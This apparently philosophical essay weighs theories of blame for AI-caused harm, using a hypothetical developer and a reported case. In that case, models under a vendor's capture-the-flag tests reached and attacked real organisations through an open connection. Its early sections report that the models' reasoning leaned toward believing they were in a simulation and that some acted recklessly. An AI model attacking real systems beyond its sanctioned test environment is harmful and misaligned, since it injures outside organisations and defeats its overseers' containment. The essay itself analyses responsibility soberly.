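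Anthropic's explanation of the models' conduct has also changed. In July it said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models good aims. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards seeing a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that some models had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that it had done so partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which also shows the risk of assigning blame based on a company's first account.

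#### Earlier warnings

There may have been earlier signs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September to complain that it had not answered important questions. He had asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen, whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, the April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and he saw nothing to suggest that its systems would ever have caught it.

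OpenAI says that the fault in Irregular's environment affected its models too, in tests that it had also expected to be isolated. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July, and that they disclosed it separately over the following weeks. Google's case dated from May, but Google says it learned of it only in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. So it seems that nobody at Google could have warned Anthropic in May.

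Irregular plays down the number of incidents. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario and which Irregular had resolved before the first disclosure. Anthropic, however, says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", but the difference matters for blame because someone who overlooked one setting once had fewer chances to notice it than someone who set up several tests and never checked any of them. Irregular also gave no total count, and The Record quotes a computer scientist at the University of Surrey who found "a lot of marketing spin" in its report. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

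### Who could be to blame for the open connection

The next table concerns the open connection only. The person in the second column could have worked at either company.

| Theorists | What would have to be true of her | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Volitionists | She believed she ought to check the connection, or follow up a sign that it was open, and did not | Anthropic says neither company knew it was open, but not whether anyone knowingly skipped a check |
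| Weaker-awareness theorists | She suspected that it might be open, or realised that nobody had confirmed it was closed | Casar asked about warnings and odd activity, and says Anthropic did not fully answer |
| Quality of will, knowledge of the facts required | She knew that the models might reach real organisations | Anthropic's denial, if true of everyone involved, would excuse them |
| Quality of will, no such knowledge required | She would have checked if she had cared more about outsiders | Only indirect evidence, such as what the companies protected and how they reacted |
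| Capacitarians | Checking was part of her job, and she had the knowledge and opportunity to think of it | The check was simple, but neither company has said whose job it was |

The indirect evidence about concern is mixed. From April, Anthropic spent a great deal of effort protecting its own systems, including its models and its customers' data. It also ran the evaluations on machines with no access to its sensitive systems. An Arpaly-style critic could say that the company made sure its tests couldn't hurt Anthropic, but not that they couldn't hurt anyone else. This is like Mara checking that the assistant can't reveal her company's own mail. However, separating the tests from its own systems was Anthropic's job, and it may have thought that sealing the outside environment was Irregular's. The tests also exist largely to protect other people from dangerous models, and Anthropic stopped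 them on the day it found the problem. Casar, though, takes Anthropic's later refusal to release the logs as a sign that it isn't treating the incidents seriously enough.

The misunderstanding between the companies is the most important detail for capacitarians. If each assumed that the other had confirmed the connection was closed, each may have thought it had a good reason not to check. Mara was in a similar position when a contractor assured her that it checked every product for leaks, but nobody has reported such an assurance here. A capacitarian would want to see the contract and the companies' messages from when they set up the tests. If the companies made the check one person's job, that person may be to blame for forgetting it. If they assigned it to nobody, the capacitarian has to ask whether whoever divided up the work could and should have noticed the gap.

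Four large AI companies used Irregular's tests, and no other client seems to have found the fault first. If none of them confirmed that the environment was closed, checking a supplier's set-up probably wasn't a normal precaution, so it is less fair to single out one employee, at least by Rosen's standard of ordinary prudence. Mason and Wilson could reply that a whole trade can be careless, and that the stakes were obvious to people who work in computer security.

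Anthropic says it approached the incidents in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for faults in the process instead of in individuals, and is treating the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Such reviews encourage people to report mistakes honestly, because they needn't fear that a colleague will use the report against them. But a company can follow this practice whether or not an employee was at fault, so Anthropic's decision not to name anyone is not evidence that nobody deserves blame. Because of this practice, the published account also omits most of what a volitionist or a capacitarian would want to know.

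Legal responsibility is a separate question. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes a lawyer who thinks a criminal complaint from one of the organisations could oblige prosecutors to investigate.

Some of the missing facts may yet come out, because Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can read the records and talk to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. On 5 November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

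## What to do when the theories disagree

A manager deciding whether Mara should run another project can't wait for philosophers to agree, and neither can a customer deciding whether to accept her apology. In version 2 of her story, where she never asks about private messages because she doesn't care, some theorists blame her and others excuse her. One response is to distinguish several kinds of responsibility, in case each side is right about one of them. Another is to treat blame as a matter of degree and try to calculate it. A third is to ask what Mara should do for her customers whether or not she is to blame.

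### Several kinds of responsibility

In 1996 Gary Watson argued that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, conduct is attributable to a person if it comes from her values and so reveals where she stands on things that matter. She is accountable for it if others may demand better of her and treat her adversely when she falls short. Watson thinks accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. If someone's terrible childhood made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn respect for others, we can still call him cruel, but we may have reason to moderate our blame.

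In version 2, Mara's failure to ask suggests that her customers' privacy matters little to her. They can think less of her, stop trusting her and tell her why. Whether punishing her would be fair is a separate question, and a volitionist will say it would not be if she never saw that she was doing wrong. On Watson's distinction, a developer may deserve criticism for indifference without deserving punishment.

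David Shoemaker adds a third kind of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argues that T. M. Scanlon's theory of responsibility confuses attributability with answerability and overlooks the importance of accountability. According to a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgment, and accountability concerns her regard for others. She may be responsible in one of these senses but not in another.

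Mara in version 4 judges that leaks are not a developer's concern, so she is answerable for that judgment even if she has plenty of regard for her customers. In version 2 the main fault is her lack of regard, which makes her accountable in Shoemaker's sense. But Watson might not call her accountable, because he uses the word to ask whether sanctions would be fair. So two people who both call Mara "accountable" may disagree about what should happen to her.

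Mason distinguishes ordinary blame for knowing wrongdoing from objective blame for a bad will. By her account, Watson thinks a bad attitude remains attributable to a person however she came to have it, whereas Mason thinks a damaging history can weaken objective blame too. She illustrates objective blame with an example of Rosen's. Kleinbart tells a funny story at a dinner party that reveals too much about his wife and upsets her. He doesn't notice because he doesn't care much about her, though he knows this about himself and takes extra care to make up for it. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mason replies that Kleinbart's wife can't reproach him for anything he did deliberately, but can blame him objectively for being a husband who doesn't love her.

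Kleinbart is easier to excuse than Mara in version 2 because he tries to compensate for his indifference and she doesn't. A developer who knew that customers' interests seldom moved her could compensate by asking a colleague to look after those interests.

#### Whether this only relabels the dispute

A volitionist can accept that Mara's indifference is attributable to her and still deny that she deserves blame, so agreeing on attributability doesn't settle the original question. Many quality-of-will theorists also reject the compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them attributionists because they hold that if conduct is attributable to a person in the right way, others may hold her accountable for it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Blameworthy*, Levy argues that they leave no room for fairly strict knowledge conditions on responsibility. The two sides now disagree about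 whether accountability follows from attributability, which is close to their original disagreement.

Some philosophers also doubt that there are several kinds of responsibility. Angela Smith (2012) defends a unified account in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same name. In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Zimmerman (2016) denies that responsibility is essentially a relation between people and rejects the popular view that it consists in answerability. He would presumably say that we can't find out whether Mara is blameworthy by listing the ways others may respond to her.

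Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, agrees with much of what Shoemaker says about why these debates are so hard to settle, but he thinks the most basic disagreement is about what role deserved harm should play in a theory of responsibility. If he is right, the objection is correct about punishment and any blame that is meant to hurt, and distinguishing the kinds of responsibility won't tell us whether Mara deserves either.

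We can still decide some things while the theories disagree. Suppose a volitionist and an Arpaly-style critic sit on the panel reviewing Mara's conduct in version 2. They can agree to write that she showed no interest in her customers' safety, since this is accurate on both views. They can also agree that she shouldn't decide on releases alone. They need to argue only about whether she deserves to suffer for what she did, and many panels don't need to decide that.

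### Calculating a degree of blame

Nearly everyone thinks that blame comes in degrees, so perhaps the theories' verdicts could be combined into a number. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a formula for how blameworthy someone is for a particular outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with how much more likely her act made the outcome than some alternative would have:

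δ = max(0, Pr(harm if she does *a*) − Pr(harm if she does *b*))

Here *a* is what she did, *b* is the alternative, and Pr is a probability assessed before she acts. If the alternative would have been just as dangerous or more so, δ is 0. The next step is to discount for cost:

degree = δ × (N − max(cost of *b* − cost of *a*, 0)) / N

Costs can include time, mental effort, distress and danger. We discount for cost because of cases like Bob's. Bob did nothing and Tom died, but Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, but we don't normally blame Bob. Whoever makes the assessment chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the costs count. Finally, we compare what she did with every alternative and take the highest result.

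#### Testing and not testing

Suppose Mara released the assistant untested, when she could have tested it first and fixed what she found, or cancelled the release. Testing would have cost her 5 units more than releasing it untested, and cancelling would have cost 90 more. N is 100. The harm is that the assistant sends private letters to a stranger.

Suppose also that anyone who had read the available material on such assistants would have put the chance of a leak at 30% without the test, 4% with it, and zero if she cancelled. Compared with testing, δ is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The discount factor is (100 − 5) / 100 = 0.95, so the result is 0.247. Compared with cancelling, δ is 0.30, but the discount factor is (100 − 90) / 100 = 0.10, so the result is 0.03. Her degree of blameworthiness is the higher figure, 0.247.

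If we use Mara's own beliefs instead, every result in versions 2 and 3 is zero, because a leak isn't among the possibilities she considers and so its probability for her is zero whatever she does. In version 1 she suspects a problem, and we can assume she thinks there is a 20% chance of a leak without the test.

| Probabilities used | Leak if untested | Leak if tested | Compared with testing | Compared with cancelling | Degree |
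|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, versions 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her own, version 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.152 | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Those she should have had | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.247 | 0.030 | 0.247 |

In versions 2 and 3, whether Mara is somewhat blameworthy or entirely blameless depends on whose probabilities we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their definition works with whichever probabilities we consider most appropriate, and that the agent's own are not always the right ones. Their examples include a driver who has had several bottles of beer and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and honestly believes it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

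A volitionist will blame the doctor only if he knew he ought to read the warnings, and will otherwise see no reason to judge him by beliefs he never had. A capacitarian will agree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, provided the doctor could have read and understood the warnings. So the choice of probabilities depends on the dispute between volitionists and capacitarians, which the formula can't settle.

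Neither choice matches a theory exactly, however. A volitionist blames Mara only if she believes she is doing wrong, whereas the formula requires only a belief that she is taking a risk. If she sees the 20% risk and sincerely concludes that the launch justifies it, the formula still gives her 0.152, but a volitionist would excuse her. Using the beliefs she should have had leaves out whether she *could* have had them, which matters to a capacitarian, and is closer to the objective standard that courts use for negligence.

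Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes the opposite choice in a related definition. He uses the agent's own probabilities, and holds that she is responsible for an outcome only if she believes she could have avoided responsibility for it by acting differently. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame but necessary for it. On his account, Mara in versions 2 and 3 would not even be responsible for the leak. But Beckers wants a definition that AI systems can use to make decisions, and a system can act only on the probabilities it has.

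#### What the number leaves out

The formula can account for overload because it includes the cost of testing. If Mara in version 3 was so stretched that running the test would have cost her 40 units instead of 5, her degree falls from 0.247 to 0.26 × 0.60 = 0.156. That seems right. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs by the agent's own preferences. If Mara in version 2 is so ambitious that she dreads a day's delay as much as an exhausted person dreads another task, testing also costs her 40 units, and her degree is also multiplied by 0.60. Quality-of-will theorists would say she is blameworthy because she cares that much more about the launch than about her customers. To avoid this result, we would have to decide which preferences she should have had, as well as which beliefs.

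The choice of N also matters, because costs hardly affect the score when N is 1,000. Mara then scores 0.259 compared with someone who tests and 0.273 compared with someone who cancels, so we end up blaming her mainly for releasing the assistant at all. The Mara of version 5, who tested carefully, also scores above zero (0.006 if N is 100 and about 0.037 if N is 1,000), because cancelling would have removed the last 4% of the risk. Every theory excuses this Mara, so a small positive score isn't enough to show that someone deserves blame.

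The formula also leaves out how bad the harm is. A developer who makes a misspelt greeting 90% more likely can score far higher than one who makes a mass poisoning 1% more likely. So the scores are useful only for comparing people who risked the same harm.

Averaging the results when unsure which probabilities to use confuses uncertainty about whether Mara deserves blame with a small amount of deserved blame. For example, someone 60% confident that only Mara's own beliefs count would give her 40% of 0.247, or about 0.1. But a man who is 40% likely to have committed a crime doesn't deserve 40% of the sentence, because he deserves all of it if he is guilty and none if he is innocent.

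The calculation is still worth doing because people have to state how likely they think the harm was, what they are comparing the developer's conduct with, and how much inconvenience they expect her to accept. Two people who disagree about Mara may find that they disagree only because one of them thinks the test was much more burdensome.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Mara could treat the leak as hers to explain and repair while leaving open whether she deserves blame, much as Rosen's blameless father still owes his daughters an apology. Philosophers have begun to discuss this response to harm caused by machines, as in *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025). It is attractive when blame is hard to assign. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze attributes the responsibility gap partly to the causal distance between designers and what their systems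 eventually do, and partly to large teams, which dilute each person's agency.

Taking responsibility in this sense is up to the developer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend the stronger claim that some people owe others an account of a harm whether or not they want to give one. They call this strict moral answerability. It is strict because it doesn't depend on fault, much as some legal offences don't depend on intention or negligence.

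Their main example is close to Mara's assistant. The head of a research group uses an AI agent to handle her correspondence, and it forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Her role obliges her to guard against such harm, so the colleague whose work leaked can demand an explanation. The head might show that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit that it did and offer an excuse. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor excuse it.

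Shoemaker would object that a person can answer for a harm only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and that she had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that even if she had no chance to respond at the moment of the harm, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type, and taking them is a way of responding to the same reasons.

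On this account, Mara owes the customer an explanation even in version 5. She can give a good one by describing her tests and saying why they missed the fault. Many people would expect this of her, and they can do so without pretending that she was careless. The reply is weaker for failures like emergent misalignment. If nobody knew of the type of harm, it is hard to say what precaution anyone had the opportunity to take. Baum and colleagues could describe the harm more generally, but then they would have to say how specific foresight must be.

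Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that strict answerability identifies who owes an account of a harm but doesn't settle who should pay compensation. Several people may owe an account of the same harm, and they think each owes it in full. For example, if an agent fails to follow reasonable instructions, both the person who gave them and the provider must answer. Their theory covers one person supervising one or more systems. They don't extend it to shared oversight or supervision by an institution, so it leaves out much of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that documents and inspection records can make it look as if someone is exercising control when nobody is.

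Taking responsibility can also fall short in version 2. If Mara refunds her customers, fixes the fault and apologises for "what the assistant did", but says nothing about her own lack of interest, she leaves out what her customers have most reason to resent. Her apology would be complete in version 5 but evasive in version 2, so we still need to know why she didn't ask before we can tell whether she has taken responsibility for the right thing. The same applies to a company that takes on the repairs, as Anthropic did after its security incidents.

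### Whether excusing ignorance rewards it

Rosen doubts that we can ever be confident that someone knowingly did wrong, so he thinks we should be very cautious about blame. A common worry is that this caution would reward developers for not checking for risks. For example, if we use developers' own probabilities in the calculation above, a developer who runs the test, learns that there is a 30% chance of a leak and releases the assistant anyway scores 0.247, while one who never runs the test scores zero.

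This is a reason to consider other developers besides one who would release the assistant whatever she found. A developer willing to fix the fault does better by testing, since her customers are safer and her score is close to zero. Volitionists may also blame a developer who avoids the test to protect her excuse, since she probably has some idea of what it would show. The worry is strongest for people like Mara in version 2, who never think of the question and so aren't trying to gain anything by not asking it.

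Blame can also discourage people from asking about risks, which is one reason companies hold blameless postmortems. Nobody seems to have measured whether blaming developers for ignorance makes them ask more or hide more.

Even if blaming Mara worked, that might not show that she deserves it. Some philosophers have thought that responsibility is only a matter of such effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible is asking whom to punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their goals. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that to hold someone responsible for an act is to think she would not have done it if given a motive not to. By Smart's test, Mara is responsible in version 2, because she would surely have asked about leaks if a leak would have meant losing the launch. In version 5 no motive would have helped,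 since she was already doing what she could.

R. Jay Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, such as resentment. These attitudes respond to what a particular person did, whereas a concern with good results extends to anyone our reaction might influence. Publicly punishing the careful Mara of version 5 might frighten a hundred careless developers into testing their products, but that wouldn't make her deserve it. Smart accepted that in exceptional cases good results could justify treating someone as blameworthy despite knowing they were innocent.

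Wallace's objection seems to rule out using incentives to settle whether one person deserves blame. But incentives may matter when we choose our practices for judging people. Manuel Vargas justifies our general system of praise and blame by how well it helps people develop the abilities that moral agents need. Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame, but he would keep some of our blaming practices because they can protect potential victims, repair relationships and help people improve. Either philosopher could support requiring Mara to have her next release reviewed.

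Mason's remarks about sanctions suggest the same conclusion. She notes that disagreements about sanctions tend to reflect people's general views about justice and punishment, and that many people think we should help anyone who needs it, whatever made them as they are. She also compares teachers who lower their standards for children from deprived backgrounds with teachers who keep their standards and work harder to help the children meet them. She thinks lower standards often harm the children they are meant to help. In version 4, Mara's colleagues could likewise accept that her trade left her ignorant and still insist that she learn to check what her software does with private mail.

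How cautious we should be therefore depends on what we plan to do. If we ask a blameless developer for an explanation, she loses an afternoon. Requiring a colleague to review her releases is a somewhat greater burden, but to justify it we need only show that she is likely to miss something again, which may be as true in version 3 as in version 2. Ending her career, or punishing her because we think she deserves it, is a serious injustice if she doesn't. Rosen's caution applies most strongly to these responses, and someone torn between the theories has good reason to hold back from them.

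A profession can also change its practices so that the theories disagree less often. For example, it could require every developer to fill in a form before a release, saying what the system could send to the wrong person and how she checked. A developer who has read that question can no longer say that it never occurred to her, so fewer releases would be like those in versions 2 and 3. The form wouldn't help with a danger that nobody has thought to put on it.
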